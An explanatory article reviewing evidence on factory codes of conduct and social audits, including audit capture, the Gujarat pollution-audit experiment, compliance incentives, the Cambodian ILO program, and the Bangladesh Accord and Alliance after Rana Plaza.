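Even an honest and skilled auditor works from a checklist, and the worst hazard may not be on it. Short and colleagues describe the health and safety checklist that one large auditing firm used everywhere. It had seven items on emergency preparedness, including blocked or locked exits, five on fire safety, eight on toilets and eight on the work floor. Each item was marked yes or no, so a locked exit and an unmarked aisle each counted as one violation. None of the four headings covered whether the building was structurally sound. In 2013, the collapse of the Rana Plaza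 building in Bangladesh killed about 1,100 garment workers.

According to RINA, the accreditation body behind SA8000 significantly revised the standard after the Karachi fire, particularly on fire safety. The revision was probably worthwhile, but a better checklist would not have been enough at Ali Enterprises, because the existing one already covered exits and the auditors had recorded them as unlocked.

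### Evidence from nearly 17,000 audits

A single disaster can't show how much any of these factors matters in general. Short and colleagues tried to measure some of them using records that one of the world's largest social auditing companies shared on condition of anonymity. They analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, mostly in clothing, accessories, electronics and toys.

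Short and colleagues tested whether the number of violations in an audit depended on who did the audit and who paid for it. Comparing different factories could be misleading because they vary in size, industry and location, so the researchers checked whether the same factory got a cleaner report when, for example, it paid for the audit rather than the buyer. They also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors and how many audits the factory had already had. They counted only the types of violation that the company's auditors interpreted the same way everywhere, which excluded union rights.

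Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8% fewer, or about 5.9, when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, and 4% fewer, or about 6.2, when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before.

An audit team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each additional year added less, and a graduate degree made no clear difference. Teams with both men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. This may be because most workers in these industries are women, and auditors told the researchers that female workers talked more openly to female auditors.

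An auditing company could easily change these things, but the managers whom Short and colleagues interviewed generally assigned auditors by language and availability. Few worried about sending an auditor back to the same factory, and several pointed out that doing so made the audit quicker and therefore cheaper.

Unannounced audits found only about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Advance notice may matter less than people think, or suppliers may keep the problems they work hardest to hide, such as false payrolls, just as well hidden when they get no warning.

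Auditors also found fewer violations at factories they had audited before. They found nearly one fewer in a factory's second audit than in its first, and nearly three fewer in its fourth. Factories may have been fixing the problems, but they may also have been learning what auditors look for, as Nike's suppliers may have done.

Short and colleagues could not settle this because they had only the auditors' counts of violations, with no separate record of how many there really were. They treated a higher count as a sign of a better audit, which is reasonable when comparing audits of the same factory. They also could not rule out that other differences between audits with different payers explained part of the result, and they called for randomized experiments.

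### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid. They also sent independent engineers to take the same measurements as the auditors, so that they could compare the audit reports with something close to the true values.

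Since 1996, a court ruling had required the more heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and sent the results to the regulator. The rules required audit teams to recertify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor for false reports, but the plant still chose and paid its auditor.

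Audit prices strongly suggested that auditors were skipping some readings. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analyzing the samples for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could be had for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), which could hardly have covered all the readings. In an earlier draft of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) reported that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses to focus on consulting.

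The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
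3. They arranged backchecks (second, independent measurements used to test whether an auditor's report was true) of a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered backchecks at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The clearest false reporting was of suspended particulate matter, the small particles in smoke. Auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers measured 59% as over it. The auditors put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, apparently because an invented reading there would pass without looking too good.

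Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plant falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The four changes cut that share by about 80%. The table applies these rates to 100 readings, assuming the plants pollute the same amount in both cases.

| Out of 100 readings | Plant hires and pays the auditor | With the four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 56 | 56 |
| Over the limit, and reported as over | 15 | 39 |
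| Over the limit, but reported as within | 29 | 5 |

Under the old system, then, the regulator would hear about 15 of 44 violations. With the changes it would hear about 39.

The changes worked by altering how the same auditors behaved, not by bringing in more honest people. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned them than when the plant had hired them. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution properly, and did so much more often when they had a financial reason to. The changes also did not depend on surprise, since auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance and only the backchecks were unannounced.

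Better reports also led to cleaner plants. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was about 203 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The improvement was large partly because many plants started so far over the limit.

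A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half got a closure warning or had their power cut in fewer than 10% of cases, while plants at more than ten times the limit did in over 70%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its pollution was reported accurately.

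Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so how much each contributed is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but other things could have changed at the same time. The researchers doubted that the parts would work well alone. Without backchecks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. Without random assignment, lenient auditors would still win more business. If the fee were too low, auditors could not afford to take the samples. The researchers also warned that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the backcheck engineers began colluding with the auditors.

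### Why 8% in one study and 80% in the other?

The 8% that Short and colleagues found is a difference in the number of violations auditors reported. The 80% that Duflo and colleagues found is a reduction in the number of false reports, which a researcher can calculate only by knowing what the true reports would have been. Because the two percentages measure different things, they don't show that the payer has only a slight influence on an audit in one study and nearly decides the result in the other.

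Short and colleagues compared auditors paid by buyers with auditors paid by suppliers, so their results would not reveal a weakness that all auditors share, such as not noticing false time sheets. Suppose that a garment factory has 20 violations, and that auditors paid by the buyer report 6.5 of them while auditors paid by the supplier report 5.9. Both miss more than two-thirds of the violations, but the comparison shows only the difference of 0.6. If the factory has seven violations, both find most of them, and the study's results are consistent with either case.

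The lack of an independent measure explains only part of the difference. Even in the Gujarat auditors' own reports, without the backchecks, the share of readings over the limit rose from about 17% to about 32%, which is still a much bigger effect than 8%. The rest is probably because the Gujarat researchers changed more about the audits. When a buyer paid for a social audit, the auditor came from the same company as before, and nobody repeated the inspection or paid a bonus for accuracy. Buyers had also nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so the suppliers in these data may have had less power over their auditors than the plants in Gujarat did.

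The Gujarat results are hard to apply to factory codes. A chemical reading is easier to repeat than an interview with a frightened worker, so a backcheck on working conditions would be less conclusive. More importantly, the law required the Gujarat audits, and the results went to a regulator that could close a plant. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. An accurate social audit goes to a brand, which can drop the supplier, help it improve or do nothing.

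## When does a voluntary code change what a firm does?

Factories mostly follow a code of conduct when breaking it is likely to lose them orders or embarrass them publicly, or when following it turns out to be profitable. A brand's code doesn't guarantee either condition. The best evidence is that buyers who act together and keep checking can get factories to obey a local law, though the gains were small and occurred only at well-run factories.

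### A simple model of compliance

A supplier deciding whether to follow a rule can weigh up four things:

- **C**, the yearly cost of complying
- **p**, the chance that somebody catches it breaking the rule
- **L**, what it loses if caught
- **G**, any direct gain from complying, such as workers who stay longer

It complies if C < (p × L) + G.

Suppose paying overtime at the legal rate would cost a garment factory $100,000 a year. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the factory doesn't pay, an auditor has a 40% chance of noticing, and its main buyer would then cut orders that bring in $200,000 of profit. The expected loss from cheating is therefore $80,000. Paying properly would also save $30,000 in hiring and training, because fewer workers would quit. Together, these make complying worth $110,000, which is $10,000 more than it costs, so the factory complies.

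Any of three changes would tip it the other way:

| In thousands of dollars | C | p | L | G | (p × L) + G | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40% | 200 | 30 | 110 | Yes |
| Audit capture | 100 | 20% | 200 | 30 | 70 | No |
| Weak penalty | 100 | 40% | 50 | 30 | 50 | No |
| Competition | 140 | 40% | 200 | 30 | 110 | No |

When the auditor is captured, it reports the problem only half as often. When the penalty is weak, the buyer cuts only a few orders because it needs the goods. When the factory competes with rivals that ignore the rule and charge less, it loses another $40,000 of business if it raises its prices to cover the overtime.

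A penalty must be much larger to make up for a captured auditor, and no penalty is large enough if the auditor never reports anything. With a 20% chance of being caught, the factory would comply only if it stood to lose more than $350,000.

The factory can also hide the violation. If a second set of time sheets costs $15,000 a year and cuts the chance of being caught to 10%, cheating costs the factory $35,000 on average, while complying costs it $70,000 after the saving on hiring. Even the factory in the starting case would then rather cheat, unless the loss from being caught exceeded $550,000.

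The brand makes a similar calculation when deciding whether to enforce its code, weighing the cost of lost production and higher prices against the risk of a scandal. Its decision largely determines what the supplier stands to lose. The model also assumes that managers know all four numbers, but managers who have never tried treating workers better may badly misjudge the gain from doing so.

Researchers have studied several conditions that might change these numbers. The table ranks them by how strong the evidence is that each one caused a change.

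| Condition, from best to worst evidence | What it mainly changes | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers jointly enforce a local law | Chance of being caught | Randomized experiment |
| A failed audit puts orders at risk | Loss if caught | Comparison of factories near the pass mark |
| Campaigners target brands | Chance of being caught, and loss | Change over time, compared with other firms |
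| Factories adopt better production methods | Direct gain | Change over time, compared with other factories |
| Countries earn trade rewards and factory results are public | Chance of being caught, and loss | Change over time, with no comparison group |
| The country has a free press and strong labor law | Chance of being caught, and loss | Correlation |
| Auditors are well trained and cooperative | Cost of complying | Correlation |

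### Buyers enforcing a local law

After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, the government of Bangladesh required factories to have safety committees, in which workers and managers look for hazards together. The state was not well placed to enforce this. A group of 29 clothing buyers, including Walmart, Costco and Target, promised to enforce it on their own suppliers through a body called the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. (The Alliance was separate from the Bangladesh Accord, a binding contract between brands and unions.)

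The Alliance introduced its programs in stages, so a researcher could choose at random which factories went first. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* describes the experiment, in which 41 of 84 factories received a little training for committee members and six months of close monitoring in 2017 and 2018. These factories had to send in reports, and the Alliance's staff followed up with emails, phone calls and visits. The other 43 carried on as before, and none of the 84 knew they were part of an experiment.

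Compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations. If factories' scores followed a bell curve, that would move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments.

Whether workers were safer is harder to measure, because a good committee may encourage people to report injuries they would once have kept quiet about. Boudreau therefore used three measures:

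- An index of physical safety and safety awareness, based largely on an independent checklist, rose by 0.16 standard deviations.
- The share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15–16%, at the 62 factories with usable records.
- Injuries in the official registers went up slightly, mostly because factories recorded more minor ones.

Together, these findings make it fairly likely that the workplaces became a little safer and that reporting improved too. A company that judged the program by its injury register would have concluded that the program had failed. The experiment was too small to show anything about deaths or severe injuries, which were the reason for the law.

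The gains went mainly to factories that were already well managed. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. This is a problem for the simple model, because the Alliance applied the same pressure to both groups. A manager who can't organize a regular meeting may find it much harder to comply than one who can, or may not know how.

At the last visit, nine or ten months after the start, the treated factories were still following the committee law better. They were also still ahead on safety, but the difference could have been due to chance.

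The committees did not noticeably reduce wages, employment or productivity. They also brought no clear financial benefit, which may be why factories had not set them up voluntarily. Boudreau adds that owners feared workers would use their new bargaining power to ask for better pay.

The factories waiting their turn were subject to the same law and sold to the same buyers, so the experiment measures the effect of active enforcement, not of the Alliance as a whole. The Alliance helped pay for the research but could not review or block the paper.

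The other randomized test, the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits, also used a legal standard, so neither experiment tested a rule that existed only in a company's code. A brand that enforces local law can at least tell a supplier that competing suppliers are supposed to obey the same rule.

Boudreau reports that Amengual and Distelhorst studied penalties at factories supplying the clothing company Gap. They compared factories on either side of the line between a passing and a failing audit grade, since these are likely to be similar in most other ways. A failing grade improved compliance if it came with a threat to reduce orders, as the model predicts. This suggests that the common separation between a brand's compliance staff and its buying staff is a serious weakness, because a factory loses little by failing an audit if the people who place the orders ignore the grade.

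### Campaigns against brands in Indonesia

Campaigners can give the brand itself more to lose. In the 1990s they concentrated on Indonesia, where dozens of contractors made goods for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) examined wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or industries, before and after the campaigns began. It measured what workers earned, a great advantage over studies that rely on audit scores.

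Wages at the targeted firms rose a lot, even after adjusting for inflation. The firms also invested less and made less profit, and smaller plants became more likely to close. Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment overall.

The Indonesian government, under pressure from the United States, was raising the minimum wage steeply in the same years. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the conditions of workers?*, tried to separate the effect of these increases from that of the campaigns. They estimated that the minimum wage raised unskilled workers' real pay by 35%, and that the campaigns added another 20% at the exporters and multinationals they targeted. The minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by up to ten percentage points, while the campaigns had no significant adverse effect on jobs.

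Such a good result may not occur everywhere. Demand for Indonesian clothes and shoes was growing at the time, and Harrison and Scorse credit this with raising employment at foreign and exporting firms despite the higher labor costs. In a slump, the same wage increase might have reduced employment. Even in the boom, some workers were probably worse off, because Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, found that plants the activists targeted were more likely to close. New jobs at the surviving plants offset these losses, but did not necessarily go to the same people.

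Profits fell, so the higher wages evidently did not cover their cost, at least in the short run. Firms seem to have raised wages because of outside pressure, and might have let them fall again once the campaigning stopped. The data cover only 1990 to 1996, so they can't show whether that happened.

Nike's code may have mattered little by itself. Nike adopted it in 1992, in the middle of this period, but Harrison and Scorse measured the effect of the publicity from the campaigns. The code may have given campaigners a useful standard to hold Nike to, but that isn't the same as a company deciding to keep its word.

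### Production methods that reward better treatment

Compliance is more likely to last if it pays for itself. Nike came across one way to achieve this when it trained its clothing suppliers in lean manufacturing, a system based on Toyota's. In a traditional clothing factory, each worker repeats one simple step, such as sewing a single seam, and half-finished clothes pile up between steps. In a lean factory, the piles are much smaller, and workers check their own work and can signal a fault or stop production to fix it. Suppliers paid tuition to send managers to a training center in Sri Lanka for eight weeks.

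Nike ran its lean production program to improve quality and delivery times and did not use it to teach labor standards. But Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke (2015), in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, found that the program was associated with better labor grades. They followed 300 factories in 11 countries from 2009 to 2013, about a fifth of which had adopted lean production by the end. They compared changes in adopters' grades with changes in the other factories' grades over the same period.

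Factories that adopted lean production became 15 percentage points less likely to get a C or D on Nike's labor audit, a large change given that about 41% of the grades at factories without lean lines were Cs or Ds. A factory could get a C if more than a tenth of its employees worked 60 to 72 hours a week, or if it paid some workers less than the legal minimum. The improvement was gradual and became statistically clear about 18 months after Nike certified a factory's first lean line.

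Distelhorst and colleagues think lean production helped because it depends on trained workers who make an effort, which gives managers more reason to pay them properly and keep them. On this account, the program worked mainly by increasing what factories gained from compliance, and did much less to make compliance easier. If lean production had simply made managers better organized, and so made every rule easier to follow, factories should also have become better at labeling chemicals and keeping exits clear, but their health and safety grades did not clearly improve.

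The Ethical Trading Initiative study found nearly the reverse, with codes doing most for safety and little for pay. An auditor can tell a factory to install a fire door, but a manager who loses money whenever a worker quits has a reason to raise pay even when no auditor is there.

Nike chose the factories by inviting large suppliers it had long worked with, and these might have improved anyway. But every supplier it invited accepted, and in the two years before adoption their grades had followed much the same path as other suppliers'. Extra audits didn't explain the result either.

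A more serious worry is that the grades came from Nike's own compliance program, and factories can easily misreport pay and hours. Factories in China, about half the sample, showed no improvement.

An earlier comparison of two Mexican factories gives more reason to be careful with audit results. Both supplied Nike, and the same compliance specialists scored them 87 and 86 out of 100. But Locke and Romis (2006), in *Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct*, found that workers at one were fairly well paid, stayed within legal hours and had a say in the pace of their work, while those at the other worked longer hours for less pay and had little freedom. Locke and Romis attributed the difference to how each plant organized its work. Two factories can't prove that explanation, but they do show that working conditions can differ widely between plants with nearly equal audit scores.

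### Trade rewards and publicity in Cambodia

Under a 1999 trade agreement, the United States let Cambodia as a whole export more clothing if conditions in its factories improved. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, set up a program in 2001 to inspect the factories, and Cambodia's government required every clothing exporter to take part. Inspectors came unannounced in teams of at least two, and the same team rarely visited a factory twice, which removed two of the problems with ordinary social audits.

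American officials considered a report on average factory conditions when they set Cambodia's export quota, so a factory that mistreated its workers could still be rewarded for the good behavior of the rest. The program partly addressed this by also publishing the names of individual factories and their violations.

Both incentives then ended. The international quota system expired in 2005, so the United States could no longer offer a larger share as a reward. The program stopped naming factories in late 2006 or late 2007; *Is there an Efficiency Case for International Labor Standards?* (Brown, Dehejia and Robertson, 2013) gives both dates. After that, only the factory, the program and subscribing buyers could see the results.

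Brown and colleagues used records of 2,113 visits to 446 factories to study backsliding, in which a factory fixes a problem and later lets it return. Backsliding became much more common once the program stopped naming factories publicly. Their estimate implies that the rate during publication was about a tenth of the rate afterward. The sharpest change came when publication ended rather than when the quotas ended, which is some evidence that publicity was by then influencing factories more than the quotas were.

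Even so, compliance kept improving for a while, though more slowly, and did not fall back to its starting level. Cambodia's share of exports did not fall either, although the government and factory owners had feared it would when the quotas ended.

More surprisingly, factories also kept most of their improvements if they had no buyer with a public policy on social responsibility. After publication ended, hardly anyone outside such a factory could see its results. Brown and colleagues infer that its managers had discovered that better treatment of workers was good for business. In their model, a factory chooses the working conditions it expects to be most profitable, given what its managers know, so it keeps a costly improvement without outside scrutiny only if the extra output is worth at least the cost. The trade agreement had forced managers to try improvements they would not have tried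 voluntarily.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Once a factory has put guards on its machines, it costs little to leave them there. Inspectors were also still visiting, and managers may have expected publication to return. The average may have held up partly because the worst factories closed. Brown and colleagues found that factories that improved their pay practices and communication were less likely to close. Every exporter was in the program, so researchers had no unaffected group of Cambodian factories to compare them with.

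The inference also doesn't quite fit the Bangladeshi experiment, where safety committees had no clear benefit for the factory. Paying workers on time and talking to them may raise output more than a safety committee does, or a year may be too short for managers to notice a benefit.

### Press freedom and national law

Cambodia's program supplied information that journalists might provide in other countries. *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) tested whether factories comply better where the press is free, using about 44,000 audits of 21,836 factories in 47 countries. One company conducted all the audits, between 2004 and 2009.

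The figures show how many fewer violations auditors found, compared with an average of 6.4 per audit, when each factor was one standard deviation higher:

| Factor | Fewer violations |
|---|---|
| Press freedom in the factory's country | 1.71 |
| Public-spirited attitudes in the buyer's country | 0.99 |
| Laws protecting unions and strikes | 0.41 |
| Number of international labor treaties ratified | 0.28 (borderline significant) |

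Press freedom had the strongest link to violations, with 27% fewer. Factory owners may behave better if a local reporter could expose them, and campaigners abroad often rely on local journalists to find out which factory makes which brand's shoes. The number of international non-governmental organizations per person had no clear link to violations, possibly because such groups go where conditions are bad.

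These results are correlations. Toffel and colleagues adjusted for national income, the auditor's training and who paid for the audit, but they couldn't adjust for every way that countries with a free press differ from others. The result on public attitudes is even less certain, because it rests on survey questions mostly about the environment, and nearly all the audits were for buyers in just three countries, the United States, Germany and Canada.

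National conditions also leave most of the differences between factories unexplained. The variance in violations within countries was about 12 times the variance between them, so a brand that moved all its orders to countries with a free press would still have many factories with violations.

### Trained and cooperative auditors

*Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) examines which factories improve from one audit to the next, using 8,677 repeat audits at 4,940 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors found an average of 7.2 violations on one visit and 5.6 on the next, a fall of 22%.

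The risk of exposure again had the strongest link to improvement. The fall would be about 33%, instead of 22%, for factories in a country that scored one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of press freedom and non-governmental organizations, roughly the increase from Vietnam to the Philippines. *Code Contingencies* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a revised version of the study, adds that suppliers also improved more when their buyers were more sensitive to exposure.

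How the audit was done mattered less. Violations fell by 23% after an announced audit and by 19% after an unannounced one. Hugill and colleagues treat advance notice as a sign of trust, and a supplier may respond to it by trying harder. Violations fell by about three percentage points more when the audit team's best-trained member had taken about 13 courses instead of the usual seven. A trained auditor can explain why a problem keeps coming back and how to fix it, which makes compliance cheaper. But training made a difference only after announced audits, perhaps because managers who feel ambushed don't listen to advice.

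The result on training has a less encouraging possible explanation. Hugill and colleagues compared factories with the same number of initial recorded violations. Well-trained auditors miss fewer problems, so a factory where they found seven probably had fewer hidden ones than a factory where a less well-trained team found seven. The next audit would tend to find fewer violations at the first factory, even if neither had changed. As with Nike's repeat audits, some of the 22% may also come from suppliers hiding problems better.

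Strong labor law had no clear link with improvement, although *Codes in Context* had linked it to fewer violations at any one time. Both findings can be true if the law affects a factory's starting conditions but not how quickly they improve. Hugill and colleagues also warn that the audits that best encourage improvement may not be the best at catching serious abuse, since advance notice helps suppliers hide it.

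## How did some codes become enforceable contracts?

Workers usually can't take a brand to court for ignoring its code of conduct. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) describes a 2007 California case in which a campaign group sued Walmart on behalf of workers over unpaid overtime, which Walmart's code prohibited. Walmart answered that it had written the code to protect its own reputation. The workers therefore had no standing to sue.

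Some brands have signed enforceable brand agreements, which are contracts with worker organizations that can be enforced through arbitration, the courts or a loss of orders. The largest followed a building collapse in Bangladesh.

### The Rana Plaza collapse

On April 23, 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, a bank, shops and offices. The bank, shops and offices closed the next day, but the factories opened, and several thousand workers went in. The building collapsed that morning, killing at least 1,138 people and injuring more than 2,000.

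The factories had made clothes for Walmart, JCPenney, The Children's Place, Primark, Loblaw and Zara's owner Inditex, among others, according to WSR Network's *WSR Success Story* (2017). Nearly all of these companies had supplier standards and said they inspected their suppliers regularly.

Two of the factories in the building had been audited under the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a program that many European retailers use. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland audited one of them, Phantom Apparel, a few months before the collapse. It said afterwards that the system it used did not cover fire and building safety (Human Rights Watch, *Germany Paved Way Revamping Social Audits, Italy Should Follow*, 2018). The firms involved also acknowledged that BSCI auditors lacked the technical expertise to assess a building (Human Rights Watch, *Decade After Rana Plaza, Safety Flaws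 Persist*, 2023).

This defense is partly reasonable, since judging whether a column can carry its load is a job for a structural engineer. But according to ECCHR's *More for show than safety*, the audit report described the building's construction quality as good. A buyer who read that had less reason to send an engineer. ECCHR, which brought a complaint against TÜV Rheinland, also says the auditors missed child labor and forced overtime, which social audits are meant to cover. The complaint ended in 2018 without a settlement.

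### What the brands signed

In May 2013, 43 companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020). More than 200 companies eventually joined. The agreement, *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), is seven pages long, and most of its 25 clauses deal with a weakness of ordinary codes and audits.

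Unions held half the votes on the steering committee that ran the program. The committee had three union representatives, three company representatives, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, and it could decide by majority (clause 4).

The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not also work for a company, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence (clause 8). The brands paid for this, each in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year (clause 24). As in the Gujarat experiment, the money came from a common fund, and a factory could not pick a lenient inspector. A brand with its own inspection program could have the results counted, but the inspector's staff still had to visit each factory at least once (clause 10).

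The inspector had two weeks to write up each visit and share the report with the factory's managers, worker representatives and the brands. The public got it within six weeks (clause 11). The program also published a list of all the factories but kept secret which brands bought from each one (clause 19).

If the inspector ordered repairs, the brands had to require the factory to finish them by a fixed deadline (clause 12). They also had to require it to keep paying workers for up to six months if it closed for the repairs (clause 13), and to let workers refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe (clause 15). This right to refuse might have saved many lives at Rana Plaza, but only if the workers had trusted it.

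Brands had to negotiate prices and other terms that made the repairs "financially feasible" for the factory, or help in another way, such as with a loan or direct payment (clause 22). They also promised to keep up their orders from their main factories for two years, as long as this was "commercially viable" (clause 23). Such promises were unusual for brands, but both phrases leave a lot of room for argument.

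A factory that refused to cooperate would get a notice, then a warning, and then lose the brand's business (clause 21). In practice it lost the business of every brand in the Accord. The Accord therefore changed nearly every factor a supplier would weigh in deciding whether to comply or cheat: engineers were more likely to catch cheating, the supplier stood to lose far more orders, and the brand was supposed to help with the cost of complying.

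Finally, the unions could enforce the contract against the brands. A signatory could take a dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, in which both sides agree in advance to accept a private tribunal's decision, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce that decision (clause 5). Individual workers could not bring a case, so enforcement depended on the unions' willingness to bring one.

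The factory owners did not sign the Accord. Donaghey and Reinecke think this made it harder for the owners to obstruct the program, but it also caused resentment in Bangladesh that later nearly ended the Accord.

### What the inspectors found

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that by March 2018 the engineers had recorded 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories, about 81 per factory, and had confirmed that factories had fixed 97,235 of them, or 74%. At the start, 97% of the factories had gates that could trap workers inside during a fire. By 2018, 96.5% of factories had dealt with this, which was roughly the same problem that auditors had failed to report at Ali Enterprises.

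The engineers also had 50 factories temporarily evacuated because the buildings were at severe risk of failing. No one can know how many would have collapsed, but a social audit would probably have passed some of these buildings.

The program was slow. In 2018, nearly five years after the signing, 1,247 factories were behind the original schedule and 823 still lacked fire detection and alarm systems that met the standard. Structural repairs lagged most, with 59% verified as complete. By then the Accord had cut off only 96 factories, so a factory that missed a deadline usually kept its customers. A stricter policy would have put many people out of work and forced the brands to find other suppliers, so the leniency is understandable, but it made the deadlines less binding than they looked.

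The *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) from the RMG Sustainability Council, which now runs the inspections, has the latest figures. By June 30, 2026, the council had recorded 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories and verified that 81% of the hazards had been corrected. The gain since 2018 is smaller than one might hope, but the 2018 and 2026 figures aren't directly comparable because new factories have joined, inspectors keep finding new hazards on follow-up visits, and in 2026 the program changed how it calculates progress.

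Brands appear to have done less well on their promise to make repairs affordable. Anner surveyed 223 Bangladeshi suppliers and found that the average price they received per garment fell by about 8% between 2011 and 2016, and that their profit margins also shrank. Prices fell by 9% for European buyers and 11% for American ones, who were more likely to have stayed out of the Accord. The survey doesn't separate Accord brands from others, and some of the fall may have come before 2013. Still, if Accord brands had been paying noticeably more to cover repairs, the gap between European and American buyers would probably have been bigger.

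### Two cases in The Hague

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought arbitration cases against two fashion brands. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers complete repairs on time and had not negotiated terms that let suppliers afford the repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret, and they are still not public.

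The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) gives the chronology of the two cases, which the unions filed in July and October 2016. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it had jurisdiction, and it planned a hearing for March 2018. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. By June both had met the terms of their settlements, and the tribunal closed the cases in July.

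The second brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories, plus $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work, IndustriALL reported. The repair money comes to about $13,000 per factory, which would cover little of the cost if a building needed new columns or a sprinkler system. The unions did not disclose what the first brand paid.

The cases probably mattered more as a warning to other brands. Nobody had been able to take a company to a tribunal for breaking an ordinary code of conduct. But because both brands settled, the tribunal never decided whether they had broken the agreement, or what "financially feasible" means. The secrecy also spared the brands most of the bad publicity of a public ruling.

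### The Alliance, a program without the unions

A second program ran in the same country at the same time as the Accord, which allows at least a rough test of whether the repairs happened because the Accord was legally binding.

Several American companies, led by Gap and Walmart, did not want to accept the Accord's legal obligations, so in July 2013 they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, the Alliance hired specialist inspectors, published their reports and cut off factories that refused to make repairs. The two programs agreed on common standards and accepted each other's inspections at the factories they shared.

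The Alliance's members could not be taken to arbitration over slow repairs, and they did not promise to maintain their orders. Still, the distinction between binding and voluntary programs is often overstated. Fasterling points out in *Bangladesh Accord laws that lack bite* that joining either the Accord or the Alliance was voluntary, and that Alliance members were also legally committed to funding the program and furthering its objectives.

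| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Union role | Half the votes on the steering committee | Advisory committee only |
| Legal duties of brands | Fees, five-year term, repairs, affordable terms, arbitration | Mainly fees, for at least two years |
| Factories covered, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, about half shared with the Accord |
| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |
| Repairs reported complete, around 2018–19 | 89% | 93% |

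The Alliance did at least as well on repairs. In its final report in December 2018, it said 93% were complete, including 90% of those most critical to saving lives, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. The Accord's 89% figure comes from Clean Clothes Campaign, which witnessed the agreement and supports it. By the programs' own counts, 428 Alliance factories had finished their repair plans, while Just Style reported that only 227 Accord factories had finished even their initial repairs.

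This comparison between the two programs has limits. The Alliance suspended a larger share of its factories, and if the worst ones dropped out of its figures, its average would have risen without any factory improving. The Accord also covered twice as many factories, and a factory could be in both programs.

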